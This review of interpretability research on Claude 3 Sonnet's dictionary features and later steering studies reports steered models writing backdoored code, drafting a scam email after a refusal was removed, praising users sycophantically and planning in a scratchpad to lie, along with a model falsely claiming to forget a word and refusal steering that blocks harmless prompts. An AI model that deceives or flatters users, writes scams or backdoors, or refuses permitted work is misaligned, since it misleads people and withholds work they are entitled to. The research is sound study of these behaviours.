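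Clamping the backdoor feature, 34M/1385669, made the model add a backdoor to a program. The code opens a port, a channel through which other computers can connect, and sends the user's input to it. Because the code includes helpful comments and names such as "socket_backdoor", it looks more like a demonstration of a backdoor than an attempt to hide one. This fits the text that activates the feature, which consists of discussions of backdoors, although the feature also responds to pictures of hidden devices.

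These single programs don't show how often clamping would change the security of the model's code. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, measured how much steering can reduce vulnerabilities. They collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used them to find the attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another) most closely related to security. Steering these heads for both security and correctness reduced the vulnerability rate by an average of 26.9 percent across five types of vulnerability, and the programs also worked correctly more often. The study did not rely on dictionary features, so it supports the general idea of steering a model towards safer code, but not using dictionaries to do it.

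### Scam emails and refusals

To test the scam-email feature, 34M/15460472, the team asked the model to write an email asking someone to send the user money. The model normally refused, explaining that requesting money under false pretences is fraud. When the team clamped the feature to 10 times its maximum, the model wrote an urgent appeal for one million dollars that cited unforeseen circumstances and promised repayment with interest.

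The request didn't mention a scam, and people often have legitimate reasons to ask for money, so the original refusal was arguably too cautious. The email's vague emergency and enormous sum are therefore better evidence that the feature represents scams than the fact that the model wrote the email. It is less clear why the refusal disappeared. The feature may have counteracted the model's training to refuse, or any change this strong might have disrupted it. Clamping an unrelated feature to the same multiple of its maximum would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a control.

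The same feature activates when the model reads a scam email, and Anthropic presumed in its announcement that this helps the model recognise scams and warn users about them. The passages that activate it most strongly include a remark that a message looks "spammy" and what seems to be a parody of a scam. Anthropic also noted that users can't clamp features themselves, and that someone with access to a model's weights has much simpler ways to remove its safeguards.

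In another experiment, the team asked the model how to make an illegal drug and calculated which features contributed most to the word "cannot" at the start of its refusal. The largest contributor was a general harm feature that activates on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. The team gave no ID for this feature, but its description closely resembles the label of 1M/954062, which the appendix lists under power-seeking behaviour.

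A feature that responds to harmful content can therefore push the model towards refusing. Anthropic proposed using its methods to remove certain dangerous subjects from a model entirely, but if the model needs a harm feature to recognise a harmful request, removing that feature could make it less likely to refuse. The experiment doesn't settle this, because attribution is only an estimate and the paper reports it for a single prompt. Ablating the harm feature on many harmful requests would be a more direct test.

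### What the existence of a feature implies

Templeton and colleagues did not think the mere existence of these features should change anyone's view of how dangerous language models are. The text used to train a model contains many stories about traitors, flatterers and killer robots, and a model that represents these concepts can predict such text better. People had also already seen the behaviours themselves in models that were jailbroken or lacked adequate safety training.

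The argument can be put in terms of probability. Finding a feature for deception should raise the odds that a model is dangerous only to the extent that the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{feature found} \mid \text{dangerous model})}{P(\text{feature found} \mid \text{safe model})}$$

is greater than 1. If training on varied text gives nearly every capable model such a feature, the ratio is close to 1 and the discovery says almost nothing about the danger.

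The team also distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. The text that activates a feature is evidence only that the model represents a subject. Clamping a feature can provide evidence of ability, as when the model wrote the scam email, but it doesn't show that the unaltered model would do the same. For the biological weapons feature, the paper reports only activating text, which shows that the model recognises the subject but not whether it could give anyone useful help.

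A model can also represent a security flaw without avoiding it, just as it can represent deception without deceiving. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, found that the activations of current language models distinguish vulnerable from secure code more accurately than the models do when prompted. Yet these models don't reliably avoid vulnerabilities in the code they write. When the researchers used the same internal information to steer Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, its security ratio rose by 8.9 percent.

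The team found it noteworthy that researchers could discover safety-relevant features at scale and intervene on them. They thought this made it important to study when the features activate, for example during jailbreaks or when a model gives advice on weapons. They said many of the features could plausibly be useful for safety, but that they had not shown this for any of them. Li and colleagues later used features to select training prompts, which is a modest example of such a use, but they did not use them to detect or prevent harmful behaviour in a running model.

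## Features for sycophancy, deception and the model's picture of itself

Sycophancy and deception harm the user, who can no longer rely on the model's answers, while scam emails and insecure code mostly harm people outside the conversation. Anthropic describes sycophancy as a model's tendency to match a user's beliefs or wishes instead of telling the truth. Templeton and colleagues present three features related to sycophancy.

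| Feature | Name in the paper | What the activating passages contain |
|---|---|---|
| 34M/19922975 | Empathy, or "yeah, me too" | People telling someone that they are also orphans, also have braces or also drink |
| 1M/847723 | Sycophantic praise | Flattery of rulers and villains, including the Emperor Nero |
| 34M/19415708 | Sarcastic praise | Online comments that pretend to admire someone's intelligence |

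The running text of the original web page always gives the praise feature's ID as 1M/847723, as does the text of the 2026 preprint. A figure in the preprint gives it as 1M/844723, which is almost certainly a misprint.

None of the printed passages clearly shows sycophancy in Anthropic's sense of giving up a true answer to please someone. The remark "I have braces, too" may well be true when a person says it, but it would be false from a language model. That may be why the paper's appendix lists the empathy feature under deception and social manipulation.

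The features for sycophantic and sarcastic praise come from different dictionaries, and the paper doesn't report whether the sycophantic-praise feature stays inactive on sarcasm, so it's unclear whether the model has separate features for sincere and sarcastic praise. Separate features would suggest that the model represents the speaker's attitude as well as the wording, because the two kinds of praise use many of the same words.

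### Praise for an old saying

To test the praise feature, the team wrote a prompt in which a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The model normally replied that the saying dates back to at least the 1800s but is still a good one. With the feature clamped to 5 times its maximum, the model called the saying brilliant, predicted that it would go down in history and told the user, "You are an unmatched genius".

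The extravagant praise is expected from the feature's label, but the model also stopped correcting a false claim, which makes the answer sycophantic in Anthropic's sense. The feature may have caused this only indirectly, because a correction would seem out of place in an answer that has just praised the user's originality. A better test would be to clamp the feature while a user states a mistaken belief, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, without asking for an opinion.

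The team compared features with directions calculated from one or two examples. Only the feature worked for sycophancy, but the direction did about as well as the feature for "agreement". Agreeing with a user is arguably closer to Anthropic's definition of sycophancy than praising one, so the features' advantage may not extend to the behaviour that matters most.

Later studies also differ over what counts as sycophancy. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) uses nearly the same definition as Anthropic. To select features, it shows a language model each feature's description and most strongly activating tokens and asks whether they relate to sycophancy. The language model could accept or reject a feature for flattering emperors, because courtiers' praise is sometimes sincere.

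*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) has a looser aim, to make the model give answers that make others feel good. In one example, a user suggests that keeping secrets from a partner can be healthy, and the steered model agrees, but many people would honestly give the same answer. The saying about roses is a better test because the user's claim is false.

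Anthropic's later "persona vectors" are directions for character traits, including sycophancy, "evil" and hallucination (stating invented facts). According to The Decoder, a strongly active sycophancy vector could be a sign that a model may not be giving a straight answer. The vectors also helped find training examples that encourage these traits, including some that had looked harmless to people or that a language model acting as judge had missed. This is a more practical use than any the Claude 3 Sonnet paper demonstrates for its sycophancy features.

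*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports that representations of emotions also influence how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 is sycophantic. A monitor that tracked only a feature for praise could therefore miss sycophancy with other causes.

### Secrecy, manipulation and hidden intentions

The team highlighted five features related to deception and the pursuit of power.

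| Feature | Name in the paper | What the activating passages contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1M/268551 | Secrecy or discreetness | Covert operations; bloodshed that must stay in the shadows; an anonymous gift to a synagogue |
| 34M/21750411 | Influence and manipulation | How to stay on a boss's radar; the way to a man's heart |
| 34M/29589962 | Treacherous turns | A company's bait-and-switch in a takeover; a prosecutor who may break a promise after a confession |
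| 34M/24580545 | Biding time and hiding strength | A man who keeps quiet for nearly ten years while wanting revenge; an army too weak to strike back |
| 34M/18151534 | Self-improving AI | Speculation about AI systems that program better ones |

Only the self-improvement feature has passages about AI. The others activate on text about people, companies and armies, some of it harmless. An alarm based on the secrecy or manipulation feature would probably go off during ordinary conversations about discretion or office politics. None of the passages describes an AI system hiding something from a user, so they can't show whether these features activate when a model does that itself.

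Templeton and colleagues clamped the secrecy feature to 5 times its maximum and let the model reason in a scratchpad before answering, where it planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. Lying goes further than the label "secrecy" suggests, since a person can keep a secret by declining to answer. The feature may represent concealment in general, or the model may have learned from its training text that people with secrets often lie about them.

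The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, found it almost charming that the model talked to itself as if narrating for a very slow audience. Characters in stories often announce their plans like this, but someone serious about deceiving a reader would have reason to leave the plan out of any text the reader might see. The experiment shows that the feature can make the model produce a plan to lie, but the plan may resemble a portrayal of secrecy more than the way a model would deceive someone in normal use.

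### A false claim to have forgotten

The paper's case study on deception uses a falsehood that the model produces without steering. The team asked the model to "forget" a word, and the model claimed it had. This can't be true, because the request doesn't remove the word from the model's context. Like most language models, Claude 3 Sonnet is a transformer, so it can draw on all the earlier text in its context each time it produces a token.

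The researchers then examined the features active immediately before the model's final response and noticed 1M/284095, which represents internal conflicts and dilemmas. The passages that activate it include a man in "a terrible quandary", someone who feels torn, and a computer enthusiast with mixed feelings about a case involving Apple. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Clamping 1M/560566, a feature for openness and honesty, also led to an accurate answer.

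Whether the original claim was deceptive depends on how deception is defined. When one person says "forget I said that" and another replies "forgotten", neither believes a memory has vanished. Mowshowitz at first thought the model was right to go along with the request and found it strange to treat this as a conflict with honesty. He changed his mind after the AI safety researcher Davidad pointed out that the default answer was obviously dishonest, though Mowshowitz still called it a social, game-playing kind of dishonesty.

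But a user might take the answer literally. Someone who has pasted a password into a conversation and asked the model to forget it could be harmed if the model falsely says it has, whatever the cause.

Deception in the stricter sense also requires the speaker to know that the statement is false. The model may have continued the conversation as a person would, without representing its own inability to forget. Its explanation under clamping shows that it could produce the correct answer, but not that this knowledge affected the false one. The case is therefore good evidence that the answer was untruthful, but much weaker evidence that the model lied.

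It is also doubtful that the conflict feature detects lying. Up to about 300 features are typically active on a token, so a researcher who reads through them is likely to find one with a suggestive label. The conflict feature would presumably also activate before honest answers to difficult questions, such as how to choose between two jobs. To test it, researchers would have to compare how often it is active before many truthful and untruthful answers to similar requests.

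Clamping the conflict feature made the model more truthful, which also fits poorly with the idea that the feature is a lie detector. Clamping the scam-email feature made the model write a scam, so clamping a feature for lying might be expected to produce more lies. One explanation is that the conflict feature represents the tension between going along with the user and telling the truth, and that at its natural strength this tension was too weak to change the answer. If so, the experiment found a way to make the model more candid, which could be useful even if the feature is poor at detecting lies.

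Ablating the conflict feature would help test this explanation. If the feature normally makes the model more candid, ablating it should make the truthful answer even less likely. Clamping an unrelated feature to twice its maximum would show whether almost any disturbance can stop the model from making the false claim. Disturbance seems a less natural explanation for the honesty feature's effect, since the feature's label predicts that effect.

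In their discussion of safety, Templeton and colleagues say that a feature's effects might differ from what its activations suggest, but that they had seen no evidence of this. The conflict feature is close to an example. It activates on passages about people who can't make up their minds, yet clamping it produced a clear and accurate explanation. The subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes the general problem as a label that names "an activation regime rather than a causal axis", meaning that the label may correctly describe when a feature activates but not what happens when someone changes it.

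The team drew a different lesson from the case, which is that a dictionary can lead researchers to explanations they had not considered, though each one still needs its own test. A conventional probe requires researchers to choose the concept first, and nobody would have thought to look for a feature for inner conflict.

### The assistant feature

Claude's conversations label each turn as coming from a human or the assistant. The dictionaries' training text contained nothing in this format, but the team found several features that activate on many such prompts. These include 1M/546766, for dialogue, and 1M/761524, for chatbots. The chatbot feature also activates on passages in which people ask Amazon's Alexa whether it is happy.

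Feature 1M/80091 activated most robustly on these prompts. In ordinary text it responds to speaker labels, such as "Host" or "Secretary", and to the idea of an assistant. The team speculated that it is important to how the model represents its assistant persona. When asked who it was, the model normally gave a long answer about being an AI created by Anthropic. With the feature clamped to −2 times its maximum, it replied only, "I am a person who is here to help you."

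The altered model no longer described itself as artificial, but it still offered to help. The feature's label would suggest the opposite, that the model would stop offering help but still describe itself as artificial, since the passages that activate the feature are mostly about speakers and assistants, human or not. One possible reason is that, in this prompt, the feature supports everything the model has learned about the "Assistant" character, including that it is an AI. Setting the feature to zero would show its contribution to the usual answer more directly than setting it to a negative value, because it is never negative in normal use.

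Sofroniew and colleagues explain why a model might need such a character. A language model first learns to continue text by many human authors. Its developers then train it to write the part of an AI assistant, much as a novelist writes a character. The developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people and fictional characters.

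### Questions about the model itself

To see which concepts the model connects with this character, Templeton and colleagues asked it questions such as "What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?" and "How do you feel?". They looked for the features that activated most strongly across these questions and removed any that also activated on "What is the weather today?". The remaining features included:

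| Feature | Shortened label |
|---|---|
| 1M/620196 | Saying "I'm fine" or giving another positive but insincere answer |
| 1M/885402 | Ghosts, souls and angels |
| 1M/566660 | Androids, cyborgs and other artificial beings |
| 1M/504281 | AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity |
| 1M/109078 | Being trapped or confined |
| 1M/194792 | Statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency |
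| 1M/383983 | Employees doing service work |
| 1M/468028 | Negation and absence |
| 1M/579238 | Characters who realise that they are fictional |

The team concluded that the model's representation of its assistant persona draws on common clichés about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised. They cautioned that an active feature for dangerous AI doesn't imply that the model has malicious goals, and that active features for consciousness don't imply that it is conscious. The model might use a feature for emotions when telling a user that it has none, or a feature for harmful AI when explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

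The list gives this explanation some support, because a model about to deny having feelings could well use features for negation and for statements that machines lack emotions. The experiment can't show whether the model used them, because the team reports only which features were active, not the effects of changing them.

The weather question is also a weak control because it differs from the others in more than subject. It doesn't address anyone as "you" or ask about a state of mind. People often answer "How are you doing?" with an insincere "I'm fine", so the feature for that kind of reply may have nothing to do with the model's picture of itself. Asking a human character in a story the same questions would separate features for the AI assistant from those for personal questions in general. The features for androids and dangerous AI would probably disappear, while those for insincere politeness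 might remain.

### Emotions and preferences

The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 goes further by linking internal representations to the assistant's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues found these representations without using a dictionary. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each one. For every emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They then removed directions that accounted for much of the variation in activations on emotionally neutral text.

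The researchers next asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The "blissful" direction tended to be more active on activities the model preferred (a correlation of 0.71), and the "hostile" direction tended to be less active on them (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" on the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77 percent of the time after the average increase and 15 percent after the average decrease.

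Across 35 emotions, a direction's correlation with the model's preferences strongly predicted the effect of steering ($r = 0.85$). The comparison with the weather question lacks this kind of causal evidence. However, steering may partly change how the model interprets an activity, and most people would also avoid an activity that sounded hostile. When such representations lead a model to behave like a person influenced by an emotion, the researchers call this pattern of behaviour a "functional emotion". They stress that it does not imply subjective experience.

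They also found that the directions represent whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, rather than keeping a lasting record of one character's mood. An emotion feature that is active on "How do you feel?" may therefore reflect what the question is about or what is needed to answer it, rather than a state the assistant was already in.

### Deception features and claims of consciousness

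Templeton and colleagues suggested future research on the features that activate when someone asks Claude about its subjective experience. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) examined a related question in other models. The researchers told each model to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input, then asked about its direct subjective experience. Seven commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described such an experience in 66 to 100 percent of trials. Six of them almost never did after control prompts, including one about consciousness as a concept. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, which also described an experience in every trial without any preparatory prompt.

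To test whether such answers were role-play, the researchers used Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and a feature dictionary available through the company Goodfire. They chose features with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the same kind of prompt, they asked the model whether it was conscious and told it to answer honestly, steering with two to four of the features together in each trial. The model said it was conscious in 96 percent of 50 trials when they suppressed the features, and in 16 percent when they amplified them.

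If the claims of consciousness were role-play, amplifying features for role-play should have made them more common. Berg and colleagues suggest that, taken at face value, the result means the models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences. They also tested the same steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and suppression gave the better score in 28 of 29 categories.

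Two checks make some simpler explanations less likely. After the control prompts, the model did not claim experience whichever way it was steered, so suppression did not just make it say yes to everything. Steering also had little systematic effect on violent, sexual and other content that models are trained to avoid, which counts against the idea that it loosened the model's training in general.

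The TruthfulQA result is harder to interpret. Both scores come from an altered model, so the gap between them doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful than usual or amplification just made it less truthful. "Suppression" can also be misleading, because the researchers added a multiple of each feature's direction to the activation instead of clamping the feature. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) steers models the same way in a study of sycophancy. If a deception feature is already inactive, adding a negative multiple pushes the activation in the opposite direction instead of removing deception. We can't infer what that direction means from a label based on text that activates the feature.

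The prompt may also matter more than the control prompts show. An instruction to keep attention on the present moment sounds like guidance for meditation, and people who write about meditation often describe awareness and stillness. A prompt to concentrate on a candle flame would test whether this style of instruction is enough without any reference to the model's own processing. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play. Features for role-play would not then reveal the imitation.

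They do not claim that the models are conscious. In their experiment, as in the case of the forgotten word, steering a model towards apparent honesty changed what it said about itself. Anyone who knows how a transformer works can check that Claude had not forgotten the word, but nobody has a comparable way to check a claim of consciousness. Steering can also produce a false self-description, as when Claude 3 Sonnet called itself a person.

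## Bias features and the measured effects of clamping

Most clamping results for Claude 3 Sonnet consist of one prompt and one answer. Features related to social bias are the exception, because Anthropic later ran standard tests on the model while steering it with 29 features, most of them related to bias or politics.

Templeton and colleagues found many features for racism, sexism, hatred and slurs. They left the activating passages out of the main paper because most are offensive, but noted that weaker activations sometimes correspond to subtler discrimination. Their main example was a milder feature, 34M/24442848, which they call "gender bias awareness". It activates on text about how men and women are distributed across professions. In one passage, female nurses in the United States outnumber male nurses roughly ten to one. Another contrasts schoolteachers, who are mostly women, with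 professors, who are mostly men.

### Two demonstrations

When asked to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and", the model normally offered five completions, three with "she" and two with "he". With the feature clamped to 5 times its maximum, it replied that the sentence typically continues with a feminine pronoun because nursing has historically been female-dominated. It added that this was an example of how stereotypes influence the way people talk about work. The answer was more open about the stereotype than usual, as one would expect from the label "awareness", but it was also more stereotyped, which one would not expect from the label.

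The pronouns alone are weak evidence, because the unaltered model's answers vary a good deal. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) includes another of its answers to the same prompt, in which five of the six completions use a feminine pronoun. The remarks about the history of nursing are stronger evidence, because neither of the unaltered answers contains anything like them.

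In the other demonstration, the team clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation. The model alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for writing it, at one point calling itself "a deplorable bot". The team found this unnerving and thought it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". A simpler explanation is that the self-reproach is also hateful, so the feature may have produced hatred of any available target, including the model. The model may also have imitated both sides of a common online exchange, in which people angrily condemn a racist post. The team stressed that the model would not necessarily say racist things in normal use, since clamping forced it to do something it had been trained to resist.

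A single example like these shows that a feature can produce a certain kind of answer, but not how often it does, whether the model becomes worse at other tasks, or whether its answers on other subjects change.

### The range in which the model still works

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, published in October 2024, addressed these three questions. The researchers chose 29 features from the 34M dictionary. Most concerned age, gender, race, disability, neutrality or politics, but some were for refusal, agreement and Asian food. The researchers steered with each feature at nine strengths, or "steering factors", from −20 to 20. The post describes this as adding a constant amount of the feature's direction, whereas the earlier paper clamped the feature to a fixed value. The two methods are equivalent wherever the feature is otherwise inactive.

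The researchers measured capability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to mathematics, and PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was highest at factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that. PubMedQA results were similar. The researchers called this range the "sweet spot" and were surprised that all the features shared it. But if the nine factors tested were evenly spaced, they were 5 apart, so accuracy could start to fall at 6 for one feature and 9 for another without a difference appearing in the results.

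On the nurse prompt, clamping the gender bias awareness feature at a factor of 12, which is outside the range, made the model talk about men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence, and its last sentence ended in garbled English. Several of the best-known demonstrations also used values outside the range. The Golden Gate Bridge and scam-email features were clamped to 10 times their maximum, and the hatred feature to 20 times. The secrecy, praise and unsafe code features were clamped to 5 times their maximum, the edge of the range.

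Ronge and colleagues object that this test shows only when steering harms the model, not whether steering works. The scores may have held up because the features had little effect. This objection doesn't hold for some features, because in other tests from the same study, steering factors between −5 and 5 changed the model's answers to political questions by as much as 50 percentage points. The objection is stronger for features that had little effect on any test. The post's finding that steering is safe in this range is therefore most useful for the few features that also had a clear effect there.

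### Effects on measured bias

The researchers measured bias with BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, which covers nine kinds of social bias. In a typical question, the model reads a passage about two people from different groups, such as a grandfather and his grandson, and must choose which of them is bad with technology. If the passage doesn't contain the answer, the correct response is that it can't be determined. The bias score rises when the model picks the person who fits the stereotype.

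As the factor for the gender bias awareness feature increased from −5 to 5, the gender bias score rose by 10 percent. A user who relied on the label might have turned this feature up to make the model fairer and would have made it more biased. The researchers suggest that the model may have overemphasised gender in its answers. They also note that an automatic label describes the topic that activates a feature and does not indicate whether the feature increases or decreases bias.

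The same feature raised the age bias score by 13 percent, more than its effect on gender bias, although it doesn't necessarily activate on text about age. The researchers call such changes "off-target effects". Several of the passages that activate the feature use statistics about a group to draw conclusions about its members. In one, the author would call a dental hygienist "she" because over 90 percent are women. A model pushed towards this kind of reasoning might apply it to age as well as gender, which could explain the effect. If so, the feature covers more than gender, and the effect on age counts as off-target only because the feature's label is too narrow.

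Two other features reduced bias. Between factors of 0 and 5, a feature for multiple perspectives and balance lowered the overall bias score by about 3 percent, age bias by 17 percent and disability bias by 7 percent, while accuracy on BBQ stayed about the same. A feature for neutrality and impartiality also lowered the scores in all nine categories, but accuracy fell slightly. This feature may make the model say that nobody can tell even when the passage gives the answer. A model that always answered this way would show no bias on BBQ but would get those questions wrong.

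The researchers estimated the model's probabilities from only 10 sampled answers per question and acknowledge that this made the results noisy. They also tested 29 features on 11 types of bias, or 319 combinations, and the post highlights some of the largest changes. A few large changes would probably appear by chance in so many noisy comparisons. The result for multiple perspectives is more convincing than any single change because bias fell across all nine categories.

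### Effects on political opinions

The political tests used multiple-choice questions to measure how often the model chose anti-abortion or anti-immigration answers. Some features shifted the answers in the direction their labels suggest. Raising the anti-abortion feature, 34M/25929790, from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. A feature for left-wing ideologies reduced anti-abortion answers by 47 points and anti-immigration answers from 25 percent to nearly zero.

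The anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. The feature the researchers chose for immigration itself, 34M/24676708, changed them by only 3.9 points. According to its description in the appendix, it activates on the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers. People bring up that idea both to endorse it and to rebut it, so there is little reason to expect the feature to favour one side.

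The large effect of the anti-abortion feature may arise because some views tend to appear together in the model's training text. Americans who oppose abortion are more likely than others to want less immigration, and the researchers suggest that the concepts behind the features may be correlated. A preliminary experiment supports this explanation. Durmus and colleagues told the model, without changing any features, to hold a certain view on one of the two subjects, then asked it about both. The table compares the change between two opposing prompts with the effect of raising a feature from −5 to 5.

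| What changed | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion feature, from −5 to 5 | +50 points | +21.6 points |
| Prompt, from generally for abortion rights to generally against | +70.2 points | +35.2 points |
| Prompt, from generally for immigration to cautious about it | +22.3 points | +47.6 points |

The abortion prompts never mention immigration, yet they changed answers about immigration half as much as they changed answers about abortion. For the anti-abortion feature, the ratio was 43 percent. Much of this off-target effect therefore seems to come from how the model connects political views, and a cleaner dictionary would not necessarily remove it.

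Prompts also had unexpected effects. The model gave fewer anti-abortion answers when told to oppose abortion strongly (68 percent) than when told to oppose it generally (83 percent). The researchers concluded that prompting and feature steering were comparable in strength and precision, but cautioned that the experiment was small. This weakens the case for steering when the only goal is to change a model's answers, because writing a prompt costs far less than training a dictionary.

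### Why activating text can mislead

In its list of lessons, Anthropic states that there is no inherent reason for a feature's effect to match the text that activates it. The weights that detect a feature can differ from the direction it contributes, and the effect of that direction also depends on the model's later layers. The autoencoder's training loss does not measure the model's output.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the difference in Google's Gemma 2 models, at sizes of 2 and 9 billion parameters. They first worked out which 20 tokens each feature's direction promotes if the model converts it straight into a prediction, skipping the remaining layers. A feature has a high input score if the tokens on which it activates most strongly are among these 20. To find the output score, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued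 the neutral phrase "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens:

$$S_{out} = P_{steered} - P_{normal}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p .$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its rank among all possible next tokens, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The score is close to 1 if amplifying the feature makes the model almost certain to produce one of the expected tokens, and close to 0 if it makes no difference.

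The two scores were rarely high for the same feature. One feature in an early layer activates on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but steering with it never produced sensible text related to the word. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature in a later layer had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

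Input scores were high in early layers and output scores in late ones, while both were low in the middle. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries come from the middle layer, where features can still affect the answer indirectly through later layers. The output score can miss this influence because it counts only specific tokens. Ronge and colleagues found that steering Llama worked best in the middle layers. A low output score there may mean only that a list of words poorly describes what the feature does.

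### Refusal and its cost

Steering could be useful for safety if it made a model refuse harmful requests without otherwise changing it. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, using Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and a dictionary of 24,576 features from its sixth layer. They had the model refuse to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 features that activated on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped candidate features to see which increased refusals on 250 other prompts. This search avoids the problem with labels because it selects features by their effects.

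The best feature, 22373, worked as intended on harmful requests. The clamp values in the table are activation strengths rather than multiples of the feature's maximum, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's factors.

| | No steering | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
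| Accuracy on MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on school mathematics | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At a value of 12, the model refused most harmless requests too and lost more than half of its accuracy in mathematics. It never refused a question on the capability tests, so excessive caution doesn't explain the drop. On MMLU, it became much more likely to choose answer C, whatever the question. In early trials, the model's answers had mostly begun to change only above a value of about 10. At 10, it had already lost 10 points on MMLU. In this model, values low enough to avoid damage mostly had little effect, as Ronge and colleagues suspected might be true of Claude.

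To test whether refusal caused the drop in accuracy, O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a feature for Western philosophy. This could reduce accuracy even more, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The drop therefore seems to come from amplifying features rather than from a conflict between safety and capability. Amplifying a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B had the same effect, raising refusals of harmful prompts from 60 to 80 percent and lowering accuracy on MMLU from 68 to 59 percent.

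The system prompt, an instruction to consider safety before answering, barely reduced accuracy but caught far fewer of the harmful prompts. It did better against attackers who worked towards a harmful request over several turns. These attacks succeeded 29 percent of the time with the system prompt, 33 percent with the feature at 12 and 56 percent with neither. On another set of harmless prompts worded to sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, the model refused 55 percent of the time with the system prompt and 46 percent with the feature.

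These costs may be smaller with better dictionaries. The dictionary for Phi-3 Mini had less than a thousandth as many entries as the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers suggest that finer features might allow more precise steering. They also propose steering only when a separate classifier suspects a harmful prompt, which would leave ordinary conversations unchanged.

### Features against simpler methods

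For two of seven concepts, including gender bias, a direction calculated from one or two examples steered Claude 3 Sonnet about as well as the feature did. Steering the model on gender bias, Anthropic's main example of a bias feature, therefore didn't require a dictionary. However, the features were easier to interpret. Templeton and colleagues could not tell what any of the example-based directions represented by looking at the text that activated them.

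Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, gave simpler methods many more examples and tested them on 500 concepts. The concepts came from the labels of public features for Gemma 2. For each concept, a language model wrote examples of text that expressed it, and the researchers used 144 positive and negative examples to train the competing methods. They then asked the steered models to follow ordinary instructions while bringing in the concept. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and the overall score was the harmonic mean

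$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}},$$

which counts as zero if any of the three ratings is zero. An answer that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question therefore scores nothing.

| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
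| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to both detect and produce the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature | Adds the direction of the feature with that label | 0.165 |

Under the formula, an answer scores either zero or at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means at most one answer in six was acceptable on all three counts. Given enough examples, even subtracting averages worked better than using the features, as Templeton and colleagues had thought possible.

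The test put features at a disadvantage in one respect, because the other methods learned each concept from examples, while a feature had only its label to connect it to the concept. A feature with the wrong label failed even if it worked well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the result. When they instead chose features by how well they detected the concept in the training examples, the steering score was slightly lower (0.157). This is further evidence that a feature's activations are a poor guide to its effects.

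Arad and colleagues repeated the test on the 9-billion-parameter model using only features with high output scores. The average rose to 0.546 in one layer and 0.470 in another, up from 0.191 and 0.140 in the original study. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes features competitive with trained methods. But features scored 0.293 and 0.387 in their set-up without selection, so selection accounts for only part of the gain. Removing weak features also removes the concepts they stood for, so the new averages cover fewer concepts than the other methods' scores, which cover all 500. Prompting scored much higher, at about 1.07.

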